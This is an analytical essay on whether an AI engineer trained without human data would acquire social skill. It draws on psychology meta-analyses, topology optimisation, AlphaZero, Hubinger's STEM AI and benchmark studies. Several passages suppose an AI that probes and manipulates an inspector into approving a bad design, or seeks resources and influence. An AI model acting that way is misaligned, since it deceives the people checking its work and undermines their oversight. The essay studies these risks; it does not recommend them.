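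Training on a broader range of problems seems to help AI systems learn. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes an experiment in which networks trained only on difficult puzzles failed or learned extremely slowly. They did much better when the training also included the simpler puzzles on which the difficult ones depended, as long division depends on multiplication. This is a reason to train an engineering AI on a wide range of mathematics and physics. It would be a reason to add writing about people, such as novels and advice columns, only if understanding people is one of the simpler skills on which engineering depends.

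The record so far is mixed. AlphaFold succeeded as a narrow system, but it performs only one task within biology, and Bensinger was talking about whole fields. The agents that designed complete processors in 2026 were general models, as he would have expected. But their developers may have chosen general models because these were already available and could write code, so the agents' success doesn't show that knowledge of people made them better engineers. Bensinger's forecast is about what people will build first, and it could be correct even if engineering and social skill had nothing in common.

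### Method and knowledge

The argument is easier to judge if we separate general methods, such as searching through options, planning ahead and testing hypotheses, from knowledge of a particular domain, such as how steel bends or what makes someone trust a stranger. Driving a red car and driving a blue car require the same methods and the same knowledge, such as the stopping distance on a wet road. Engineering and psychology, by contrast, share much of their method but very little of their knowledge.

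Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as mostly a matter of learning method. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies advises readers to judge how general a mind is by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. It compares two people who have just moved to a new town. One memorises the way to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while the other studies a map. The one with the map can drive to places she has never visited, and could even do a better job of designing another town's streets. But the example also shows a limit of method, because she will need a new map if she moves again, however good she is at reading them.

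*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the supplement, explains that two minds with the same starting information will tend towards the same predictions as they get better at predicting. Minds with different information needn't, so better method alone doesn't guarantee agreement. The page also describes the standard way to score a prediction, which is to take the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. In base 2, a perfect prediction scores 0, and worse predictions score lower.

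Suppose that an inspector skips the heat calculation in 80 per cent of the designs she checks. An AI that knows this will predict a skip with 80 per cent confidence, and its average score will be:

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ −0.72

An AI that knows nothing about inspectors, and has no reason to favour a skip or a check, will give each a probability of 50 per cent and score −1 every time. It could be the best engineer in the world and still score no better, because it can't work out what this inspector does on a Friday afternoon by reasoning about heat.

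The AI may learn her habit quickly, though. Suppose it sees ten of her reports and she skipped the calculation in eight. Adding one to the count of each outcome gives an estimate of 9 ÷ 12, or 75 per cent. If her true rate is 80 per cent, the AI's average score on later reports would be 0.8 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.25, or about −0.73, which is almost as good as if it knew her exact rate. Ten reports would be enough to predict this one habit, but the AI would learn much less from them about what she believes, whom she trusts or how she would react to a lie.

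A system with good general methods might also seek out the information. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that predicting well often involves planning, because a predictor may have to design and run an experiment. An engineering AI that wanted to predict the inspector could submit slightly different designs and see which ones she questioned. It would need contact with her and some reason to care how she behaves.

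Engineering and manipulation also share fewer methods than the argument implies. The supplement uses Stockfish, a chess program, as an example of a system that is extremely good at achieving its goals within one narrow domain. Stockfish beats people without studying them, mostly by searching for moves that work even against the best reply. Someone trying to talk an inspector into approving a bad design can't list all of her possible replies and has to predict the one she will make. Engineers can also test thousands of designs in a simulator without the failures making later tests harder, while a manipulator may get only one or two attempts before the target is on guard. An AI that had learned engineering through easily repeated trial and error might therefore lack some of the methods that manipulation requires, as well as the knowledge.

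Yudkowsky's conclusion is convincing for a general model, which has learned about people from human text and can apply whatever methods it picks up from engineering to that knowledge. For a people-free scientist, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that it could learn about people quickly if it had the chance. Its speed would depend on how much of its method carried over and how much contact it had with people. It would learn slowly if it only received written problems and returned designs, but faster if it could exchange emails with its inspectors, because every reply would give it new evidence about them.

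## What do human minds show about the link?

Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether skill with people is a separate ability or just general intelligence applied to people. If engineering and social skill rest on the same reasoning abilities, as Yudkowsky argued, someone who is good at one should usually be good at the other. In humans, people who are good at one are only slightly more likely to be good at the other.

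### How closely the two abilities go together

*Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021) combined 87 studies with 24,627 participants, most of them college students. It compared "people-centred" abilities, such as recognising emotions, with "thing-centred" ones, such as handling numbers, picturing how objects move and spotting abstract patterns. For people skills, it included only tests with right and wrong answers, not questionnaires in which people rated themselves.

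Their results are correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means that the scores match perfectly, and 0 means that one says nothing about the other. One way to picture the values in between is to pick two people at random and ask how often the one who scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance is ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π, where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. Bryan and Mayer's averages then work out as follows:

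| Abilities compared | Correlation | Chance that the same person scores higher on both |
|---|---|---|
| Two thing-centred abilities | 0.74 | 77% |
| Two people-centred abilities | 0.43 | 64% |
| One of each | 0.29 | 59% |

So if one person is better than another with numbers or shapes, there is about a 59% chance that they are also better with people, compared with 50% if the skills were unrelated. The correlation between emotional intelligence and reasoning about shapes and space was even weaker, at 0.17.

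A superhuman engineer would be at the far end of the scale, where even a weak correlation has some effect. Suppose an engineer outscores 999 people in every 1,000 on thing-centred tests. That puts her about 3.1 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above average. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.29 gives an expected score with people of about 0.9 standard deviations above average, which is better than roughly four people in five. Still, about one such engineer in six would be worse than average with people. These estimates assume that the correlation stays the same among exceptional people, which it may not.

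### How good are the tests?

The best-known test of theory of mind in adults is "Reading the Mind in the Eyes". Participants see 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes and, for each, choose which of four words best describes what that person is thinking or feeling. *Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) combined 77 correlations between this test and intelligence, from 3,583 people, and found an average of 0.24. *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity* (Murphy and Hall, 2011) reviewed other tests of how well people read others and found a correlation with intelligence of 0.19 across 2,988 participants.

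These figures are lower than Bryan and Mayer's 0.29 partly because Bryan and Mayer corrected for unreliable tests. When test scores depend partly on luck, the measured correlation is weaker than the real one. The correction divides the measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Tests of emotional intelligence had an average reliability of 0.74. If the other test had a reliability of 0.85, a measured correlation of 0.23 would become 0.23 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.85), or 0.29.

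The correction can't help if a test measures the wrong thing. Someone who doesn't know one of the four words may choose badly however well they read faces. *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test* (Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2015) found that scores on a short version were strongly related to vocabulary. Baker and colleagues also cite a correlation of only 0.29 between the Eyes test and two tests that use stories about social situations. If all three tests measure theory of mind, their scores should be more strongly correlated.

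The test has some support. *Mentalising Moderates the Link between Autism Traits and Current Gender Dysphoric Features* reports that it distinguishes groups of autistic and non-autistic people even when the groups have similar verbal ability, and that its scores correlate with those on other theory-of-mind tests after controlling for IQ. The weak link between intelligence and social ability is probably real, since it appears with many different tests, but poor tests may make it look weaker than it is.

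### Interest in systems and interest in people

Engineers might also differ from other people in what they care about. *Testing the Empathizing–Systemizing theory of sex differences* (Greenberg, Warrier and colleagues, 2018) used questionnaires given to more than 670,000 people, mostly in Britain, in connection with a television documentary about autism. One questionnaire measured "systemizing", the drive to analyse or build systems that follow rules. Another measured empathy, both recognising what someone else thinks or feels and responding with an appropriate emotion.

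Among the 634,955 participants who were not autistic, the correlation between self-reported interest in systems and empathy was −0.21. In a random pair of these participants, the one more interested in systems will also report more empathy about 43% of the time. In a second sample of 14,354 people, who completed longer versions of the questionnaires, the correlation was −0.015, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored about 1.1 points lower on empathy than people in other jobs, compared with a gap of 1.9 points between the average woman and the average man.

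These are people's descriptions of themselves, so they don't contradict the small positive correlations from tests of ability. An engineer who finds small talk dull may still be good at guessing what a colleague wants. But if people who like systems spend less time thinking about other people, some of the difference in their social skill could come from having less practice.

### Autism

The evidence on autism doesn't fit the stereotype of technical ability without social understanding. The 36,648 autistic people in Greenberg and colleagues' sample scored lower on empathy and higher on systemizing, on average, than non-autistic people, but the two groups overlapped considerably. Given the size of the gap, a randomly chosen non-autistic man would score higher on empathy than a randomly chosen autistic man only about 61 times in 100. When the researchers compared each person's two scores, about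 38 per cent of the autistic men and half of the autistic women were balanced or stronger on empathy. Autistic people were also no more likely than others to work in science or engineering.

Greenberg and colleagues think the lower scores mainly reflect difficulty working out what other people are thinking, and they cite experiments suggesting that autistic people's emotional response to others is intact. Psychologists often test this ability to work out others' thoughts, called theory of mind, with a false-belief task, in which the participant must recognise that someone believes something untrue. Baker and colleagues point out that some autistic adults pass these tasks but still have pervasive difficulties in social life.

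The survey relied on self-reports and reached only people who could complete it online, so it provides little evidence about autistic people with severe intellectual disabilities. It does support the claim that technical and social strengths can differ considerably within one person. None of this evidence describes a group of engineers who have no model of people at all.

### What happens in the brain

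Brain scans can show whether people use different parts of the brain to think about objects and about minds. Fischer, Mikhael and colleagues (2016), in *Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference*, showed 12 people videos of unstable towers of blocks. Sometimes the participants predicted where the blocks would land, and sometimes they judged whether there were more blue blocks or yellow ones. Both questions were asked about the same videos, so any difference in brain activity had to come from the question. Eleven regions responded more strongly to the question about where the blocks would land.

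The same people then watched pairs of dots moving around an arena. In some videos the dots bounced like billiard balls, while in others they seemed to interact socially, as when one chased the other. One dot would disappear, and the participants had to imagine where it was going. Five of the eleven regions responded more to the bouncing dots than to the social ones, even though both tasks required participants to predict movement.

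Other regions are more active when people think about minds. The best known is the temporo-parietal junction, towards the back of each side of the brain. Carter and Huettel (2013) note that it is active in almost every imaging study of social thinking, although researchers disagree about what it does.

Jack, Dawson and colleagues (2012), in *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains*, went further and argued that social and physical thinking suppress each other. They scanned the brains of 45 students who were reading short stories and watching videos. In one story, the driver of a moving snowmobile fires a flare straight up and then slams on the brakes, and the student must say whether the flare will land in front of the snowmobile. In another, a girl sneaks sweets out of a jar, feels guilty and puts them back, and the student must say whether her mother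 knows.

The social tasks raised activity above its resting level in one network of brain regions and lowered it below that level in another. The mechanical tasks did the reverse. Scans of 396 other people at rest showed almost the same regions working in opposition. Jack and colleagues concluded that the brain limits people's ability to think in both ways at once.

People can be good at two things without being able to do both at once, as a pianist may be an excellent typist but can't type while playing. Fischer and colleagues also pointed out a weakness in the experiment. The mechanical questions were about what would happen next, while the social ones were about what someone was thinking at that moment, so some of the difference could come from prediction in general. Jack and colleagues also cite studies in which parts of both networks were active together, which they attribute to those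 tasks requiring both kinds of thinking.

Fischer and colleagues' results also give Yudkowsky's view some support. About 45 per cent of the brain tissue they linked to physical reasoning also responded to harder memory tasks, both verbal and spatial, so some of it seems to belong to a network that people use for many kinds of difficult problem. They compared this to a graphics chip, which was built to draw images but also turned out to be good at simulating physics and training neural networks. The chip does very little for a word processor, and human reasoning about objects may likewise share machinery with only some other tasks.

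### Do people who read others well manipulate them?

Even a strong link between engineering and understanding people wouldn't settle whether good engineers could manipulate anyone. Psychologists have mostly studied who is inclined to manipulate, rather than who is good at it, using the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to deceive and use other people for one's own ends).

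Intelligent people don't seem to have more of the Dark Triad traits. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, by O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, tested the "evil genius" hypothesis on 48 samples and found no consistent relationship. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, which drew on 143 studies, reached much the same conclusion. Clearer Thinking reviewed both and reports correlations between −0.06 and 0.08.

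People with more emotional intelligence may even be less inclined to manipulate. Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018) report a correlation of −0.29 between emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism. Results are less clear for emotional manipulation, such as making someone feel guilty to get one's way. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Manipulation*, with 5,687 participants, found a correlation of 0.10 with one pair of questionnaires and −0.16 with another.

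These averages can hide people who understand others well and use that understanding against them. Nagler, Reiter and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Is there a "dark intelligence"?* that people with dark personalities use emotional intelligence to manipulate others emotionally. Greenberg and colleagues describe psychopathy as roughly the opposite of autism, because people with psychopathy can usually work out what someone else is feeling but have a weak emotional response to it. So being able to read people doesn't guarantee caring about them, and an AI might acquire the ability without any of the concern that restrains most humans.

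Most of this evidence is about how often people try to manipulate others, and little of it shows how well they do it. Someone who admits to manipulating others may be bad at it, and a skilled manipulator has a good reason to deny it. *Behind the mask of manipulation*, a thesis on the dark triad, comes closer to the question of skill. It reports mixed evidence on whether manipulative people are better at theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. A direct test would count how often people succeed when they try to deceive or pressure others, and compare the results with their theory-of-mind scores.

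### Engineers who grew up among people

Correlations measure how differences between people are related, so they can't detect an ability that everyone in the sample shares. Suppose that nobody can become an engineer without first learning to understand a teacher. Every student in Bryan and Mayer's samples had already learned to do that, so this requirement would not affect the correlation. Engineering and social skill could therefore have zero correlation even if engineers need a basic understanding of people.

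The small positive correlation is also hard to interpret. It might come from general reasoning that people apply both to machines and to each other, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests. But good schooling, good health or a large vocabulary could raise both scores even if the two abilities had little in common.

Children usually learn to pass false-belief tasks before they start school, so human engineers generally have a theory of mind years before they design anything. They then learn mathematics from teachers and textbooks, and find out from colleagues why a design failed. We can't tell from their success which of these social abilities and experiences an engineer needs and which are just part of growing up human.

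In *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence*, Völker (2020) tested 188 students and found that their ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions correlated mainly with general knowledge, verbal fluency and knowledge of word meanings. Völker suggested that these emotional abilities may depend on building up relevant experience. If so, an AI scientist with no experience of people would lack much of what it needed to handle them, however well it reasoned. But all 188 students had spent their lives among other people, so the study couldn't show whether general reasoning is enough for social skill without that experience.

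## How far can an AI engineer get without learning about people?

Human engineers all grow up among people, but much engineering software contains no information about people. Some of it already does particular design steps better than any engineer. It is less clear whether such software could do the rest of the job.

### Finding the stiffest shape

Topology optimisation is a method for deciding where the material in a part should go. Suppose an engineer wants a bracket to hold up a shelf. The program divides the available space into small blocks and gives each one a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then looks for the densities that make the bracket as stiff as possible with a limited amount of material:

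minimise UᵀKU, subject to KU = F and total volume ≤ the limit

F lists the forces on the bracket, U lists how far each point moves, and K, the stiffness matrix, describes how strongly the blocks resist movement. UᵀKU is the compliance, which measures how much the bracket deforms under those forces.

For example, if a force of 100 newtons acts on a single spring with a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre, KU = F gives a movement of 2 millimetres, and the compliance is 2 × 50 × 2 = 200. Under the same force, a spring twice as stiff moves 1 millimetre and has a compliance of 1 × 100 × 1 = 100.

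The stiffness of each block depends on its density. Ferrari and Sigmund (2020), in *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization*, use this rule:

stiffness = E_min + densityᵖ × (E₀ − E_min)

E₀ is the stiffness of solid material, and E_min is a tiny value for empty space. Engineers often set the power p to 3, as *Neural topology optimization* (2024) notes. A half-dense block then uses half the material of a solid block but provides only about 0.5³, or one eighth, of its stiffness. The program therefore tends to make every block either solid or empty.

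The program starts with a rough layout and solves KU = F to find how the bracket bends. It calculates how much the compliance would fall if each block were slightly denser, moves some material to the blocks where it would help most, and repeats. Ferrari and Sigmund's program does this on a laptop for hundreds of thousands of blocks, more than any engineer could compare by hand.

The user supplies the supports, the loads, the volume limit and any regions that must stay solid or empty. People affect the design only through these inputs. For a footbridge, somebody has to estimate how many pedestrians might stand on it at once, but the program receives only the resulting force. Ten 70-kilogram people press down with about 6,900 newtons, and bricks of the same weight in the same places would produce the same bridge. The program can't represent a pedestrian's fear when the bridge sways, so an engineer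 who cares about that has to turn it into another limit, perhaps on how far the deck may move.

Neural networks can learn this kind of design without reading any human text. In *OAT3D*, Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 501,865 structures produced by a conventional solver. They chose the loads, supports and dimensions at random, so their data contain even less about people than a collection of real bridges would. On 2,000 new problems, the model proposed a structure in 1.2 seconds on average, while the solver took 54.9 seconds on the same hardware. But the model's proposals were rougher and needed ten steps of ordinary optimisation to come within 5 per cent of the solver's compliance, which reduced the speed advantage from about 45 times to 3.65 times.

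The model can only find the stiffest layout within a rectangular space. *Optimize Any Topology* (2025) describes an earlier model, trained on 2.2 million structures, that its developers called a first step towards general models for physics-based design.

### Proteins and board games

AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures that scientists have worked out in the laboratory. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes a protein's amino acid sequence and similar sequences from related proteins. It returns the position of every heavy atom in the protein, with an estimate of their reliability. In a blind test in 2020, its median error along a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

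AlphaFold's inputs and outputs can't describe a person's beliefs, so it can't represent a patient who refuses a drug or a company that would prefer a cheaper one. Its training data reflect some human choices, since scientists decide which proteins to study, but atomic positions reveal very little about why they chose those proteins.

AlphaZero used even less human material, learning only from the rules and games against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained its network to estimate from a board position which moves were promising and how the game would probably end. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, then the world-champion program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the rest.

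During training, AlphaZero also came to play the twelve most common human chess openings, although it had never seen a human game. It could rediscover them because they are good chess, which it could work out from the rules alone. It had no comparable way to learn that beginners tend to panic when short of time.

Silver and colleagues used one general method to train a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Similarly, a company could use one method to produce a superhuman bridge designer and a superhuman circuit designer, neither of which could do the other's job.

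Chess also tests whether superhuman skill brings an understanding of people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) measured how often chess programs chose the same move as a human player in the same position. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched at most 46 per cent of human moves. The researchers then trained networks of a similar design, called Maia, on 12 million human games at each of nine skill levels. Maia's best result was over 52 per cent.

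A strong chess program can predict a good deal of what people do because people often play good moves. Under the broad definition of a human model, the chess program Leela has a crude one, though nobody built it in. But this model is generic. One version of Leela matched 40 per cent of moves whether the players were weak, average or strong, whereas each Maia network did best on players near the level it had learned from. An engineering AI might likewise predict what a competent inspector will say about a sound design, because the inspector will usually be right. It would have much more trouble predicting her mistakes, which a manipulator would want to know about.

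### Hubinger's people-free scientist

An AI scientist that hadn't learned about people would have to be far broader than any of these systems. In 2020, Hubinger assessed his version of such an AI, called STEM AI, against four criteria, and it didn't clearly pass any of them.

The first was outer alignment, or whether people would be happy with a system that pursued its training objective as well as possible. Hubinger thought they probably wouldn't be. A system that solved scientific problems as well as possible might seek resources and influence to help it solve more of them, and this could bring it into conflict with humans.

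Inner alignment asks whether training produces a system that pursues the intended objective at all. Hubinger was unsure about this. He hoped that a system which thought only about science would never reach the dangerous behaviour, but he noted that it could create other models that did think about the outside world. He suggested either preventing the system from doing any optimisation of its own or making sure that it ignored the longer-term consequences of its answers. He expected both to be easier in a system that didn't model people. (Whether such a system would be safer overall is a separate question from whether anyone can build it.)

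He gave no firm verdict on training competitiveness, or whether developers could afford the method. It depended on how hard scientific problems would be for machine learning compared with language or robotics. Machine learning had already made progress in theorem proving and protein folding, but nobody knew how far that progress would go.

He considered performance competitiveness one of the biggest problems, because a system limited to science and engineering couldn't do most of the work that people want from advanced AI. Such a system might still be worth having, because a cure for a major disease or a breakthrough in nanotechnology could be worth more than everything else. It also couldn't help researchers make later AI systems follow human wishes, since that work requires thinking about humans.

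### Can a machine learn to reason without human examples?

In February 2021, Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote Thoughts on Human Models, asked Rohin Shah whether an AI could do superhuman scientific work without learning about people. Shah thought it almost certainly could and gave AlphaFold as an example. But he would probably have bet against an AI learning to reason well about science in general that way. He argued that without human examples, the system would have to go through something like evolution to discover how to reason, and that learning from humans would be far easier.

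Garrabrant replied that developers wouldn't have to start from nothing, because they could build in some of what people know about good decision-making without giving the system any information about people. He also doubted that human reasoning was a much better guide than theories of how an ideal reasoner would decide. Shah tentatively disagreed. He thought each piece of good reasoning that developers specified would speed up the learning, and that humans could supply a great many.

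When asked how anyone would build such a system, Garrabrant pointed to programs that play Go. He suggested that something like self-play might work in simulated physics or in mathematics, where a system could learn which concepts are useful for solving problems. Another participant observed that these methods suit problems that a computer could in principle solve by brute force. Garrabrant hoped a system could become very good at such problems and then apply its skill to science, but he didn't know how to get from there to something like a reliable brain scanner.

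His suggestion is more convincing for mathematics than for physics. A chess program can play millions of games quickly, and the rules determine exactly who won. A program can check a formal proof with the same certainty. Simulations of the physical world are slower and less reliable. Jumper and colleagues report that predicting protein structures from physics alone had proved difficult even for moderately sized proteins, because the simulations needed too much computing power and the physical models weren't accurate enough. AlphaFold succeeded by learning from laboratory results instead.

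That points to a third source of training data, which Garrabrant's examples leave out. An AI scientist trained without data about people could learn from measurements, such as protein structures, telescope images, and records of which alloys cracked. These data aren't about people and don't depend on an accurate simulator. But they are slow to collect, and working out the structure of a single protein can take months or years.

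Leaving people out also limits how developers can train the system. Developers who give feedback only on results can score a finished bridge by its stiffness and weight. Process feedback also requires people to judge whether each step of the reasoning was sensible, and the system can learn how people think from those judgements. Shah guessed that process feedback would increase the amount of human information in a physics system about tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. He thought it would add only about 1 per cent in a system for sales or marketing, because the task already involves so much information about people.

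### Many narrow services or one general model?

Perhaps a collection of narrow systems could do the work of a single AI scientist that knows nothing about people, so nobody would need to build one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each of which does a limited task. In his example of engineering design, one component would discuss with the customer, in ordinary language, what they want to build, and another would turn the rough idea into a technical specification. The core components would propose designs, simulate them, score them and try again. The system would keep successful designs in a library for later use.

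Drexler expected real systems to divide the work even more finely, because designing a circuit, designing an aircraft frame and synthesising a molecule require different methods. He applied the same reasoning to medical research, where separate systems could develop techniques, model cells, run experiments and compare proposals. He also argued that specialisation would tend to sustain itself, since a component that did work outside its task would be less efficient, and developers would replace it with one that didn't.

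A core of this kind could work with no model of people, much as Ferrari and Sigmund's program does. But Drexler wanted the wider system to predict what people would approve of, so that it would include features they expect and drop options they would hate. The components that talk to customers would need to understand language and human concerns. His proposal therefore confines knowledge of people to the parts of the system that people deal with directly.

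*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post from more than four years later, argues that Drexler's plan for comprehensive AI services (CAIS) overlooked the economics of general models. Developers who train a new model for every task pay the full cost each time, but if they train one general model first, they can adapt it cheaply to each task. In the post's invented example, automating one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each task. One task costs the same either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion separately and only $1.009 trillion with a general model.

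The post concedes that specialised models are cheaper to run, so it expects companies to adapt general models to particular jobs and then shrink them. The result might look like Drexler's collection of services, except that most of the services would be made from a few general models and could retain what those models had learned, including about people.

This argument doesn't require the shared model to learn from human text, since a model of physics, chemistry and code could also spread its cost over thousands of engineering tasks. But companies already sell general models to lawyers, students and programmers, who help pay for training. An engineering firm that adapts one of these models pays only the $1 billion in the example. A firm that wants an AI scientist that hasn't learned about people has to pay for a new foundation model, and can sell it only to customers who have technical problems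 and know how to specify them.

### What specialised and general systems have achieved

Results from 2025 and 2026 give each side some support. In structural engineering, Chen and colleagues' specialised model learned entirely from computed structures. Specialised systems also remain strong in biology. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes new work with RFdiffusion, a program that designs proteins. Some of its designs bound to their targets about as tightly as antibodies used as medicines.

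The same review covers biological foundation models, which learn from large collections of biological data and are meant to handle many tasks. Their breadth probably makes them closer than AlphaFold to an AI scientist that hasn't learned about people. NTI found that they still had trouble with cases very different from their training data, such as the effects of mutations in viruses, and that purpose-built tools still beat them at specific tasks. This suggests that breadth is hard to achieve even within biology. The problem could equally come from a shortage of biological data, so the finding doesn't show that training on human text would fix it.

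General models have done better in chip design, and Krishna and colleagues' processor is one example. The work included reading a specification, writing code and tests, and finding out why something had failed. Human text contains many examples of people doing each of these things, but very few of anyone placing a million blocks of material by hand.

Materials science may need both language models and physical simulations. Latent Space's newsletter article *The Scientist and the Simulator* points out that designing new materials and curing cancer are not only problems of language. Even a language model that has read everything chemists have written about an alloy may still need a simulation or a lab test to determine whether a new version will crack.

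Scientists and mathematicians use general models a great deal. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports an average of 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced topics in mathematics and the hard sciences, from about 1.3 million users. These figures measure demand rather than discoveries, and many of the messages may have been requests to explain a paper or correct code.

So far, specialised systems have done best on problems with a fixed form and plenty of data or a reliable simulator, while general models have done best on work that moves between documents, code and tests. This pattern comes from only a handful of cases, and more spending on specialised models could change it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that most AI models for science come from universities and governments, while companies dominate general-purpose AI. If companies spent as much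 on specialised science models as on general ones, the specialised models might handle a much wider range of problems.

### The price of leaving out human text

Board games are one measure of what an AI loses without human examples. The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from human games. AlphaZero used none, and Silver and colleagues found that it overtook that version after eight hours of training. Removing the human games did no visible harm, but AlphaZero's design had also improved in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Training on human games did help when the task was to predict human moves, raising the best score from 46 per cent to over 52.

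We can't infer from these figures how much worse a broad engineer would be without human text, because Go has complete rules and engineering doesn't. The computing time needed to produce replacement data gives some idea of the difficulty. Chen and colleagues used about 51,800 hours on graphics processors to produce their structures, which would keep a single processor busy for almost six years. Their structures covered one class of problem, so if an engineer had to master a thousand classes and each took as long, the total would be nearly 52 million hours. The real figure could be much lower if learning one class helped with the next, or much higher for problems such as turbulence that are harder to simulate.

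A direct test of Shah's bet would compare two models of the same size, trained with the same amount of computing. One would learn from ordinary text, and the other from equations, code, measurements and simulations, with as little as possible about people. Researchers would then give both models engineering problems, some fully specified and some vague. If the second model did worse only on the vague problems, it would mainly lack knowledge of what people want, which a person could supply. If it also did much worse on the fully specified ones, Shah would probably be right that machines learn how to reason from human text.

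The researchers would have to decide whether to train the second model on textbooks. A textbook on bridge design contains the equations an engineer needs, but it also warns about the mistakes students usually make. The model would learn a little about human error from the book, but without it would have to work out much of bridge design from the data.

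## Do general models gain social skill as their technical skill grows?

A general model first learns about people from human text. Developers then make it a better engineer by training it further on mathematics, science and code. If this further training also makes the model better at understanding and influencing people, every improvement in engineering will increase the risk of manipulation. If it doesn't, developers could keep improving the model's engineering while its social skill stayed roughly at the level it reached from human text.

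### Do all the scores rise together?

Researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, to measure what a model can do. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 language models on 12 tests of subjects such as arithmetic, history, ethics and health. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. One common factor explained 66 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in human intelligence tests.

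If the 12 tests were uncorrelated, the largest component would explain about one twelfth of the variation, or 8 per cent. If every pair of tests had a correlation of r = 0.73, it would explain 75 per cent, from the formula (1 + 11r) ÷ 12. Ilić and Gignac's figure is lower partly because their method separates out the variation that only some of the tests share.

Other collections of tests show the same pattern. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation among 77 models, and three components about 97 per cent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found strong positive correlations across 39 models and 14 benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used newer and more varied benchmarks,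 the first component explained about half of the variation. These collections consist mostly of mathematics, code, science and general knowledge, so they can't show directly whether social skill belongs to the same factor.

Even if they included social skill, the correlation wouldn't show that technical skill causes social skill, since something else could raise both. Suppose models' technical and social scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with the amount of computing used to train them, and are otherwise unrelated. The two scores will then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other.

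Within each family of similar models, Ruan and colleagues could predict the first component almost perfectly from the computing power used in training. Epoch AI warns that release dates can also inflate correlations, because a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test. But the number of weights in a model had a correlation of only 0.54 with Ilić and Gignac's common factor, so size alone would produce a correlation of about 0.29 (0.54²) between two tests. Better training data may account for much of the rest, but so might a real shared ability.

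Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The small second component in Epoch AI's data is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. It separates Anthropic's Claude models, which were better at operating computers and worse at vision and advanced mathematics than their overall scores would predict. If the contingent explanation is right, social skill has risen because developers wanted chatbots that understand their users, and a company that wanted an AI only for engineering could stop working on social skill.

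### Training one model on mathematics

A better test is to train a single model further, only on mathematics or code, and measure its other abilities before and after. The model's size and earlier training data stay the same, so any real change must come from the new training.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave one copy reinforcement learning with results feedback. They trained another copy to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. Both copies saw only mathematics problems. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

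| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
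| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics clearly helped with other subjects. The planning score rose more than the mathematics score, which supports Yudkowsky's view that hard technical problems teach general methods. The benefit was smaller for common sense and almost zero for following instructions. The large gain in conversation may be partly superficial, since a model that has only been pretrained often doesn't answer in the form a test requires.

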